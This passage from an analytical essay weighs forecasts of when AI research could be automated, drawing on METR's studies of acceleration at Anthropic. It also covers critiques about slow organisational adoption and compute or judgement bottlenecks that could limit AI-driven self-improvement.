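The case for 2027 rests mainly on a METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate from this finding when the AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
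| Extrapolating how good AI is at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the extra speed that each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The five methods nearly agree, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if they used different data. They rely heavily on data from one company, and partly on its employees' impressions. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of progress as fast as METR's estimate implies. That forecast was too slow, which supports an earlier date, but the error also means that the model needs repair, and the group had not settled on an explanation.

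Still, one strength of the argument is that the threshold it concerns is inside a few companies, whose staff already use AI all day and whose managers want to automate research, so nobody has to persuade a hospital or a bank to reorganise.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. They think that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

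Household appliances support their view of adoption, since products built around the same electric motor spread at very different speeds. An AI model is perfectly standardised and costs almost nothing to copy, but fitting it into a company's records, rules and habits is customised work, which tends to be slow. The flat profit figures fit this account. The jump in freelance projects fits it less well, because a client can hire an AI for a single project without reorganising anything.

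Both views could be right, since researchers at one laboratory could be replaced years before most offices change much. The views conflict over what happens next. If automated research quickly produces AI that can do whole jobs with little help, organisations will need to change less, and the history of appliances will be a poor guide. If the models stay weak at judgement, research will be slow to automate, and the 2027 dates will slip.

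### AI that speeds up its own research

Every extrapolation so far assumes that the drift stays constant. AI could break that assumption in a way solar modules could not, because AI systems can help design their successors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that this has begun. METR had access to internal data and combined many test scores into one index. The index's yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, a factor of 1.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The 95% range for that factor is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues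 use.

The 80% is explicitly a guess, and outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

A smaller experiment gives similar evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment was a pilot on one easily scored task, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI.

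Catching up can also look like acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that this happened with a jump in OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text. According to gw, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then released two years of ordinary human research progress at once. METR considered such causes at Anthropic and concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the faster progress there, but its evidence for that is redacted.

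Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people tend to draw together. Davidson thinks the study strongly supports the first, that AI will soon automate AI research. The support is weaker for the second, that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. The second conclusion requires better models to produce still better models, with each round faster than the last, even with a fixed supply of chips. Experiments need chips, so at some point extra AI researchers may spend their time waiting for results. The doubling of speed so far rules out the strictest versions of this objection, but not a bottleneck that appears later.

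Work that AI can't do would also limit the loop. If AI did four fifths of the work of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only five times as fast. The open-ended tasks that models are worst at, such as choosing what to study, could easily make up the remaining fifth.

METR's 3.6-month doubling time already includes whatever help AI has given, so applying another factor of 1.7 would count that help twice. The forecast depends on whether the doubling time changes from here. If it stays constant, a horizon of a working year is about 22 months away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it is about 17 months away, and if each takes 10% longer, because chips or judgement become scarce, it is about 29. Four quarterly changes are too few to distinguish these paths.
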